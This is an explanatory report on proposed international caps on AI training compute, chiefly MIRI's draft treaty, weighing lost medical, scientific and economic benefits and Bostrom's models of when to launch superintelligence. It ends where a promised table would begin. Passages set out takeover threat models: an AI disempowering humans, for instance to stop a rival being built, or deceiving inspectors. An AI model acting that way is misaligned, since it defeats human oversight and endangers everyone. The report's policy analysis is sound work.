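# Objections to low caps on AI training: lost benefits and development outside the agreement

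## What is a low training cap, and why would it sit below existing models?

A training cap is a legal limit on the computation a developer may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several groups have drafted international treaties around such a cap, hoping to stop anyone from building an AI system that could take control away from humanity. Some drafts set a low cap, far below the computation used to train models that people already use every day and that the drafters regard as safe. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete treaty text with commentary. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published it in November 2025.

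### Training scale, capability and takeover

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. The kind of AI model behind a chatbot contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. During pre-training, a computer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Post-training adjusts the parameters again, often by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give answers similar to those that succeeded at a task. A model's training FLOP is the total number of operations across both stages.

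More computation has generally produced more capable models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computing power behind top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, the most capable at a given time.

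Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, which researchers call algorithmic progress. A limit on FLOP is therefore only a rough limit on capability. In *AI leaders say they want transparency* (2026), Bachler and two colleagues at Our World in Data point out that outsiders cannot tell how much of the recent progress came from computation and how much from know-how, because the leading companies do not publish their training figures.

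The drafters want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The legal definition in the MIRI text is narrower, covering only AI whose abilities are so far beyond human ones that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on course to make such a system safe. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line, and nobody can work out a model's goals from its parameters or set them by hand. A capable enough system with the wrong goals might disempower humans on purpose, for instance to stop them from building a rival to it, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

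Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation can help build the next, and Scher and colleagues think this loop could lead to greatly superhuman systems within months or a few years. In this debate, a sudden takeover is one in which an AI system quickly gains lasting control over humanity, with little or no usable warning. Experts disagree widely about the odds. In a 2023 survey that the MIRI text cites, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

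### The terms of the MIRI agreement

The United States and China would lead the coalition and hold vetoes over its decisions. The central rule would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance and would be monitored, while runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

To get approval for a run in the middle band, a developer must report its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then agree in writing before the run starts. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The Technical Body can halt the run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour.

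Models that predate the agreement stay in use, whatever their size. Developers may train them further, but with no more than 10^23 FLOP, the same limit that applies to the post-training of new models. Scher and colleagues explain that by mid-2025 the world already had between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the parameters of many were free to download. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could still stop people from substantially upgrading them.

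Inspectors also need to know where the chips are. The agreement measures computing capacity against the H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, and allows no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. That much hardware cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week and a run of 10^24 takes about two years. At half that rate, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, the larger run would take four years. Somebody could break the cap on an unmonitored cluster, but they would have to keep the run secret for years.

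The agreement also restricts research that would make training more efficient, and it lets the Technical Body exempt particular uses such as medical technology. All the numbers can be revised. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body can change a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the change needs the Executive Council's approval. The authors expect the halt to last, possibly for decades, until researchers can build superintelligence safely.

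### How far below existing models the cap sits

When MIRI wrote the agreement, the cap was just below the compute used to train three models close to the state of the art: DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The largest models had already used far more. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4.

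The largest training runs of 2026 are larger still. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run in its data. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, repeats a larger figure from *The New York Times* for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In December, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed an upper bound on the training compute of most of its 2026 releases. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the disclosure. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more.

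| Model | Training FLOP | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3 × 10^24 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10^24 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | above 10^25 | more than 10 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | at most 10^26 | at most 100 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^27 | nearly 1,000 |

Few of these numbers come from the developers, and Bachler warns that outside estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. Even a 30-fold error would leave the largest runs far above the cap. A run at exactly 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, so the ban would affect far more than a handful of giant companies.

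### The argument from an unknown danger point

MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but the cap limits training computation as a proxy for capability. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it once it exists, and by then a model able to take over may be impossible to contain. They can estimate training FLOP before the run begins, and inspectors can check the figure by watching the chips.

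Setting the cap well would require knowing the danger point, meaning the capability at which a system could take over, or the training scale that produces it. Nobody knows where it is. The usual forecasting tools are scaling laws, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues documented in 2020. These laws use results from small training runs to predict how far a larger run will reduce a model's "loss", a measure of how badly the model predicts text that was not in its training data. Developers value these predictions. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training.

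Even with a forecast of a model's loss, it is hard to predict how dangerous the model will be, because no formula converts loss into the ability to automate AI research or deceive an inspector. Some researchers use benchmark scores to link the two, but this works only if the benchmark matches real-world ability, which is notoriously hard to ensure. The scaling laws also hold only for fixed algorithms and data quality, and both are improving quickly. Finally, loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage in which, as Kaplan describes it, models learn to solve science problems and write code.

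Given this ignorance, the authors compare the consequences of setting the cap too low and too high. If it is too low, people go without useful models until the parties raise it, which the agreement allows. If it is too high, somebody may train a system that no one can stop, and the parties would have no chance to correct the mistake. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible driver brakes hard.

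The reasoning can be put as a small calculation, although MIRI does not write it this way. Let p(C) be the probability that the danger point lies at or below a cap C, let B(C) be the value of the models that the cap permits, and let L be the loss from a takeover. Raising the cap is worthwhile only as long as the added benefit exceeds the added risk:

B′(C) > L × p′(C)

Suppose that raising the cap tenfold adds one percentage point to the chance of takeover, and that a takeover kills everyone. With about eight billion people alive, expected deaths rise by 80 million. The models allowed by the increase would have to do a great deal of good to outweigh that. The range between the cap and the point where models become dangerous is the safety margin. Models in this range would be safe, but the cap bans them because nobody can tell in advance where the danger begins.

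The argument so far supports stopping, but it does not justify setting the cap a hundred or a thousand times below training runs that have already taken place. GPT-4 did not cause humans to lose control of the world, so a critic can fairly ask why the law should forbid a new model of the same size.

MIRI's main answer is that training methods are improving. It cites an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and it suspects that the current pace is much faster. It also imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after publication. On the threefold estimate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP achieved in late 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B were trained with roughly that much computation, so the cap is less severe than it looks.

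Setting the cap below existing models leaves a margin for improvements in algorithms. If the restrictions on research failed completely and methods kept improving threefold a year, it would take a little over six years before a run at the cap could match a run of 10^27 FLOP using today's methods. At tenfold a year, it would take three years. With a cap at the present frontier, there would be no such delay, and the first developer with a better algorithm could legally surpass every existing model.

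Another worry is that existing models are already close to being dangerous. MIRI thinks AI systems might be able to do frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years, and it cites OpenAI's stated plan to build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Tests are a poor guide to how close existing models are, because they often miss some of what a model can do. Existing models have not taken over, which is good evidence about those models as people have used them so far, but weaker evidence about a new model of the same size trained with next year's methods.

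These answers justify a margin but don't determine how large it should be. Someone who accepts them all could still choose a cap of 10^26 FLOP if they put the danger point far above 10^27 and trust the restrictions on research, or 10^22 if they are more worried about algorithms. Practical enforcement is a reason for a higher cap, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 on 1,000, but MIRI says it gave this consideration little weight. It describes its thresholds as a best guess and admits that adopting them would also risk setting the cap too high, since 10^24 FLOP might already be enough for superintelligence.

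Arms control treaties have set limits below existing levels before. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up more than four thousand warheads each. Their own proposal is milder than either treaty in that its signatories would keep all their existing models.

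### Earlier treaty drafts

The figure of 10^24 FLOP is older than the MIRI agreement. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, written at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" at that level, with regulation starting at 10^21. His treaty goes further than MIRI's by prohibiting the possession and use of systems above the threshold as well as their development. That would have taken GPT-4 out of service in 2023 and would remove every frontier model today. Miotti expected algorithmic progress to make the threshold less effective, so the parties would meet at least once a year to review it. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, describes a route to such a treaty in which the United States and the United Kingdom would first impose caps at home, and the first country to do so would then draft the global moratorium.

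Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argued for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has the same FLOP limits and 16-chip rule as the MIRI agreement. According to a footnote, 16 chips is double the limit that the book calls clearly safe. The draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of 15 states that settles most questions by majority vote. A developer in the monitored band could proceed if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The MIRI agreement, which came later, instead gives the decisions to the United States and China and never treats silence as consent.

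### The conceded costs and the two objections

MIRI acknowledges that its proposed agreement has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues say in their introduction that it gives up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead in AI. They add that inspections could leak sensitive information, that industry and financial markets would bear costs, and that governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They argue that the present course is worse on abuse of power, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also grant that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technology and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. MIRI says that a threshold set too low would forgo a huge amount of value. It accepts these drawbacks because it considers a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

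Critics press two of these drawbacks much harder than MIRI does. The first is that, while the cap holds, the world goes without the medicine, science and economic growth that the banned models would have produced. If the danger point is far away, people will have lost years of those benefits for very little protection. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that this is why most proposals for a limit plan for its eventual end. The second is that a cap doesn't bind outsiders, meaning states that have not joined the agreement and firms working beyond its reach. Even an agreement between China and all the members of NATO might, on Finke's assumptions, leave out states with a small but real capacity to build frontier AI. If one of them keeps developing while the signatories hold back, it may take the lead and gain the power to decide how much care to take,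 and the signatories will have given up their own models without removing the danger.

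## Which benefits would be lost, and which would remain?

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would leave existing models in use, and its training cap of 10^24 FLOP is high enough for most specialised scientific tools. The clear loss would be the benefits that only stronger general models, such as the successors to GPT-6 and Claude, could provide. Nobody can measure that loss directly, because every benefit recorded so far came from a model that would stay in use.

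### What existing models already do

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports one of the largest trials of medical AI, in which about 106,000 women in Swedish breast cancer screening were randomly assigned to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI system scored each scan for risk, and a second radiologist read only the riskiest ones. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of the cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs working without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be chance. Interim results also showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading work, according to the medical news outlet ecancer (2026). The AI in this trial was a narrow image reader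 that dates from 2021 or earlier, so a cap on new training would not affect it.

General models help with medicine too. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI describes a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that directs general language models through a diagnosis. MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. This is weaker evidence of a health benefit than the Swedish trial, because the study used simulated cases and so could not measure whether patients got better.

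General models have also begun to do work that used to need specialised ones. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The proteins were meant to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding across five targets, although specialised models had helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News (2026) summary of a report in *Nature*. Binding is only an early step towards a drug, but at that rate a laboratory could find a binder by testing a few dozen designs.

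All of these systems already exist, so all of them could stay in service if inspectors at the monitored sites can tell a chip that is running an old model from a chip that is training a new one. Critics tend to overlook this condition. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster links between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could slow the links down to hinder training. If they still cannot be sure what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. Scher and colleagues think monitoring will usually work, and they decided against proposing that the world's AI chips be destroyed, partly because so many people benefit from them. They are confident because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to do much dangerous research by themselves.

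### What specialised models could add under the cap

Biology is a good test of how much a cap of 10^24 FLOP would hold back specialised AI. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, about half of which design proteins or small drug-like molecules. Only a few of their developers published enough information to estimate the training computation. Those estimates range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, and the largest are about a hundred times smaller than those for frontier training runs.

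A few of the leading biology models exceed the cap. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues estimate the training FLOP of Evo 2 and several other models in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. For models without a published figure, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, the basic unit of training data. In a DNA model, one token is usually one letter of DNA. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* reports that the largest version of EDEN, a DNA model from the company Basecamp Research, has 28 billion parameters and was trained on 9.7 trillion letters, so the rule gives about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The figure for ESMC comes from the model's page, *ESMC 6B*, published by the biomedical research nonprofit Biohub.

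| Biology model | What it learned from | Training FLOP | A new run of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, large version | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | banned |
| EDEN, largest version | DNA | about 1.6 × 10^24 (rule of thumb) | banned |
| ESM3, largest version | proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | banned |
| xTrimo | proteins | 6.0 × 10^23 | needs approval |
| ESMC 6B | proteins | 2.4 × 10^23 | needs approval |
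| Evo 2, 7-billion-parameter version | DNA | about 1.0 × 10^23 (rule of thumb) | needs approval |
| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.26 × 10^22 | needs approval |

A rough comparison of the two versions of Evo 2 suggests that biologists would have lost some accuracy under the cap but kept a useful tool. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in DNA from across the whole tree of life. Researchers can change a letter and see how improbable the result is according to the model. A change that evolution has rarely tolerated is more likely to be harmful, so this helps to sort harmful mutations from harmless ones in genes such as BRCA1, where some mutations cause breast cancer. The large version, which a cap would have banned, was better than the small one at spotting the effect of deletions in certain kinds of RNA, and its scores tracked the stability of human RNA more closely. But Brixi and colleagues ran several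 of their basic tests only on the small version, and it had learned the main patterns.

Protein design does not need a frontier model, because a specialised model can do it with little computation. Biohub used ESMC as the foundation for ESMFold2, which predicts the shape of a protein. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* reports that ESMFold2 matches or beats Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. Biohub also ran ESMFold2 in reverse to design proteins that would bind to five therapeutic targets, and found high hit rates in the laboratory. OpenAI set GPT-6 the same kind of task. If the estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra is about right, it used some four thousand times as much training computation as ESMC. The two groups did not run a matched comparison, so their hit rates cannot show which model is better.

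Biology is also limited more by the amount and quality of data than by computation, according to Epoch AI. Funders seem to agree. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announces $1.8 billion, from Biohub, the US government, Google DeepMind and others, for laboratory measurements, computing and open datasets. A cap would not affect most of that programme. Researchers could also keep adapting older models, which is how about one in five of the models in Epoch AI's database were made. The allowance of 10^23 FLOP for further training is about 4% of the computation originally used to train Evo 2, which is plenty to teach it a narrow task but far too little to build its successor.

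The cap would become more restrictive over time. In a smaller dataset, Epoch AI found that the training computation of leading protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021. At that rate, a successor to ESMC would reach the cap in a little over a year. Tools that predict one specific property, such as AlphaFold, use about a tenth as much computation as those language models, and that amount has grown more slowly, so they would take longer to reach the cap.

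### What only stronger general models could add

One way to estimate the remaining loss is to suppose that a cap had started in November 2025, when MIRI published its draft. Developers would have kept the models they had then, with small updates, and the models of 2026 would not exist.

The clearest loss would have been in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). A month earlier OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI, 2026). In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026),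 the writer Benjamin Todd recalls predicting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. With the models of late 2025, mathematicians would probably still not have either proof.

*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers used about 950 AI agents to search a huge DNA database. Mostly on their own, the agents found a system of enzymes that resembles CRISPR, the basis of a major gene-editing tool. Anthropic's experts don't yet know what the enzymes do, so nobody can say whether the discovery will be useful.

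If a cap began today, the models that produced these results would stay in use, and mathematicians could go on proving theorems with them. To use the achievements of 2026 as evidence of what a cap might prevent, critics must therefore assume that another year of progress would resemble the last.

One of the boldest forecasts comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei runs a company that sells these models, which is a reason to discount his optimism, though in the same essay he asks the industry to slow down. He wants developers to take enough time to make each model safe, but says explicitly that this does not mean halting training. A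 person can thus believe in very large benefits and still accept some delay, though Amodei's forecast counts against a halt that lasts for decades.

### How quickly the gains could reach people

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the result. Alpöge's proof came in Lean, a programming language in which a machine verifies every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) records that Lean's community certified the proof the next day. The Swedish screening trial, by contrast, enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its full results in 2026. Better AI could not have shortened the wait to see which women developed cancer between screenings.

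Scientists are already noticing that the slow stages of research matter more. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers, who come from Google, Google DeepMind and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. These are the scientists' own impressions, and Google has an interest in the hours saved but less reason to exaggerate the backlog.

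Supporters of a cap can use this finding, but slow trials alone don't make delay harmless. If a drug always takes ten years to get from idea to pharmacy, having the idea three years late means having the drug three years late. Delay can be harmless, though, when there is a backlog of drugs to test. Suppose laboratories can test 100 candidate drugs a year and have 300 waiting. If new ideas stopped for three years, the laboratories would be just as busy, and patients would lose nothing as long as the waiting candidates were as good as the new ones would have been.

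Critics can challenge that last condition. Suppose that one in ten of the waiting candidates works and that a stronger model could raise the share to one in five. Over three years, the same laboratories would find 60 working drugs instead of 30 with the same number of tests. Stronger models might also design better trials or run automated laboratories, which would increase testing capacity. The backlog is therefore a reason to expect smaller losses from a short halt, but a much weaker reason to expect them from a long one.

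Nick Bostrom, a philosopher sympathetic to building superintelligence, writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that medicine from systems just short of human-level general intelligence would lower death rates only slowly. If he is right, raising the cap somewhat would recover little of the lost medical benefit in the first years. Dramatic gains would require systems much closer to those the cap is meant to prevent.

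Outside science, the slow stage is adoption. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit had stayed flat at 37%. Businesses are still learning to use the models they already have. But some may be waiting for more reliable models, in which case freezing AI would also freeze part of its adoption.

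### The economic loss

Investors have put money into AI expecting models to keep improving. Nvidia's chips train and run most of these models. Its quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, with about 93% coming from data centres, Xinhua reported in November 2026. Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July.

Under a cap, OpenAI and Anthropic could go on selling access to their existing models, although competitors would have time to catch up and prices would probably fall. Nvidia would lose the orders for larger training clusters. It could also lose much of its other growth, because the agreement lets the United States and China limit yearly chip production to replacing old chips and a modest expansion for approved uses. Scher and colleagues do not estimate these costs.

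A fall in share prices is different from a loss of benefits to the public. The data centres would still exist, and cheaper access to existing models would benefit their users. If the optimists are right, the larger loss would be forgone economic growth. In simple growth models, AI that can replace human labour raises the growth rate tenfold or more. Economies today can quickly build more machines but not more workers. If AI systems could do the workers' jobs, an economy could spend its output on building more AI systems, which would produce still more output. Critics who find this convincing compare a pause on AI to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have held back almost every later technology too.

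The fair comparison is between continued progress and AI frozen at its present level, since frozen AI would also add to growth. Estimates of how much it would add are little more than informed guesses. Some observers expect growth well above 5% a year even if the basic intelligence of AI stopped rising in 2027, because engineers would keep adapting it to robots and other machines. Others doubt that robots will spread so fast. They point out that developers train robots partly in simulations, which need a lot of computing power, so limits on chips would slow robotics too.

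The size of the loss depends heavily on these guesses. The world economy now grows at roughly 3% a year. If it grew at 5% during a ten-year halt, it would end the decade at about 1.6 times its present size. If it would have grown at 30% without the halt, ten times the current rate, it would have reached nearly 14 times its present size. The halt would then leave the economy less than an eighth as large as it might have been. If stronger AI would have raised growth only from 5% to 6%, the halt would leave the economy about 9% smaller.

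Nobody has measured economic growth near 30% a year, and the models that predict it assume AI that can do nearly every human job. One of those jobs is AI research, and Scher and colleagues want to stop before any system can automate it, because they fear that AI improving AI would lead to superintelligence. The highest growth forecasts therefore assume the kind of AI that the cap is meant to prevent. They are relevant to the benefits of a safe superintelligence, but are little help in estimating what people would gain from a model only somewhat stronger than today's.

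### Exemptions, and who would grant them

Supporters of the cap answer the objection about lost benefits partly by pointing to exemptions. The MIRI agreement allows them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the head of the Coalition Technical Body considers safe. An exempt run may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and exempt runs below the cap may get a presumption of approval. The agreement also permits and encourages research on particular applications, including drug discovery, materials, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the research does not advance general AI abilities.

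Suppose a group of Swedish hospitals wanted to train a cancer model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. They would need an exemption from the head of the Technical Body, whom the United States and China appoint jointly. Either of those countries could veto the exemption, and Sweden would have no vote. The Body and the two countries' inspectors would then carry out their usual checks, and either could refuse the run or demand changes. The Body's staff would get supervised access to the training data, which might include patient records. The article on training sets no deadline for any of this and doesn't limit the grounds for a veto, so a government could in principle hold up a medical model because a rival's companies would profit from it.

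One reason for such a strict procedure is that a company could call a general model medical to escape the cap. Another is that a real biology model can itself be dangerous, since some of the knowledge that helps to design a drug also helps to design a pathogen. For this reason, Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data. Few developers take comparable care. Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of the biology models in its database and safeguards of any kind for 3.2%.

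The ban on general research is a harder problem for the exempt uses. Specialised models borrow most of their methods from general ones, so the ban may do more than the negligible damage outside AI that Scher and colleagues hope for. Protein language models use a technique developed for text, and the makers of Evo 2 copied their training schedule from large language models, starting with short stretches of data and moving on to long ones. They also used a new architecture (the basic design of the network) that processed sequences a million letters long three times as fast as a standard one. Such an architecture could also help to train a general model, so if someone invented one after the agreement began, officials would have to decide whether it counted as forbidden research.

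Even a permitted invention could be hard to use, because every model in the table above is large enough to be restricted to the approved list of techniques. MIRI explains that monitored runs could use algorithms from before the agreement, but inspectors would treat later ones as violations. The Technical Body can add techniques to the list, but it keeps the list to stop general methods from advancing. Computing for specialised AI would also cost more than it otherwise would, because the agreement bans the design of more efficient AI chips for every purpose.

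The damage to biology would probably be moderate at first, because data are the main constraint and the methods of 2026 are already good, but it would grow as the halt went on. A narrower ban, covering only methods tested on general models, would spare biologists, but it would also let AI researchers develop better methods on DNA and later apply them to text.

The exemptions also help least with benefits that come from general models, where the critics' case is strongest. MAI-DxO diagnoses patients with general language models, and GPT-6 designed its proteins with the same abilities that it uses to write code. A developer who wanted a better diagnostic system of this kind would need a better general model, and no exemption for medical technology could permit that model without permitting everything else it can do.

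## How many years of life would delay cost people alive today?

Better diagnosis and new drugs matter mainly because they keep people alive, so critics of a halt often measure its harm in deaths. Matthew Barnett, a writer who opposes pausing AI, argues that delaying major medical discoveries by ten years could contribute to the early deaths of around a billion people alive today.

Barnett's figure of a billion deaths during a ten-year delay is somewhat too high at present death rates. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) uses a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year and 620 million in ten years. At that rate, a billion deaths would take about sixteen years. Yearly deaths will rise as the world's population ages, so a ten-year delay later in the century would come closer to Barnett's figure.

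Even the figure of 620 million deaths depends on AI otherwise preventing every death, including those from car crashes, wars and famines. Only a superintelligence that could stop ageing would come near that. How fast the treatments spread matters little, for the same reason that slow drug trials alone do not make delay harmless. The share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent matters much more. If AI would prevent half of them, 310 million people would die because of the delay, and if it would prevent a tenth, 62 million would.

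Barnett's estimate also assumes a ten-year delay in medicine. A ten-year cap on training would probably delay medicine by less than that, because researchers would keep their existing models and could go on training specialised ones.

A loss of 620 million lives is just under 8% of the eight billion people now alive. Counting lives alone, a ten-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about eight percentage points. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of one point would be enough. But saving a life may mean giving someone one more year or a thousand, so Bostrom counts years of life instead.

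### Launching now or never

Bostrom, who introduced many people to the idea that superintelligence could destroy humanity, asks in this paper when to launch one if only the interests of existing people count. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, because it judges a choice by its effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, people who are never born because of an AI takeover do not count as losing anything.

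Yudkowsky and Soares called their book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everybody now alive will otherwise die within a few decades. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease rather than to someone playing Russian roulette, as other writers have, because the roulette player was in no danger before the game. Without an operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. The operation carries a much larger risk of immediate death but offers many healthy years if it succeeds. The patient might also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

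His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. Average life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median person is a little over 30, so Bostrom takes the average person to have about 40 years left. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who kept that death rate for ever would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

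(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The general condition, which also allows life to get better or worse, is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, and m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. At a constant death rate, average remaining life is one divided by the rate, so m0 is 1/40 for an average of 40 years and m1 is 1/1,400 for an average of 1,400 years. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%.

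The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence raised average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, launching would be better than never launching only at risks below 33%. Unequal access matters less. If one person in ten got the full 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the limit would be 77%.

Some readers took the result to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. According to a footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, x can also stand for the expected share of people whom the launch would kill. A commenter on the forum version pointed out that the formula would therefore equally justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he had never called the risk acceptable and had shown only that average life expectancy goes up. He added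 that deliberately killing people at random may be wrong for reasons unrelated to averages. His defence of the arithmetic is fair, but in making it he concedes that a higher life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

The comparison is also a weak objection to a temporary cap. Scher and colleagues want a halt that lasts until researchers can build superintelligence safely, so their proposal would delay its launch without ruling it out.

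### How long it pays to wait

Bostrom's second model lets people choose the launch date. The risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and falls as safety research advances, at a continuous rate r. After t years it is p0 × e^(−rt). Average remaining life is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) / m1

The first part is the time that people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies three things: the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that the launch goes well, and the long life that follows. To find the best date, Bostrom sets the derivative of E(t) to zero. The answer is to wait until the risk has fallen to

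p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

If the risk is already lower than that, the model says to launch at once.

If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% of its current value each year, r is about 0.105 and p* is 0.0243 divided by 0.130, or about 19%. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. Average remaining life is about 910 years with that delay and 700 years without it.

When the risk from a launch is 50%, a year of safety research removes about five percentage points of risk. During that year 2.5% of people die, but a launch would have killed half of them anyway, so waiting lowers overall survival by only about 1.25 points and is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to 19%, another year of research removes only about two points, which roughly equals the survival lost to that year's deaths.

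The table gives the best wait under other assumptions. It corrects one entry from the paper, which printed 14.3 years for a 95% risk falling 1% a year. A forum reader noticed the mistake, and the formula gives 31.4 years.

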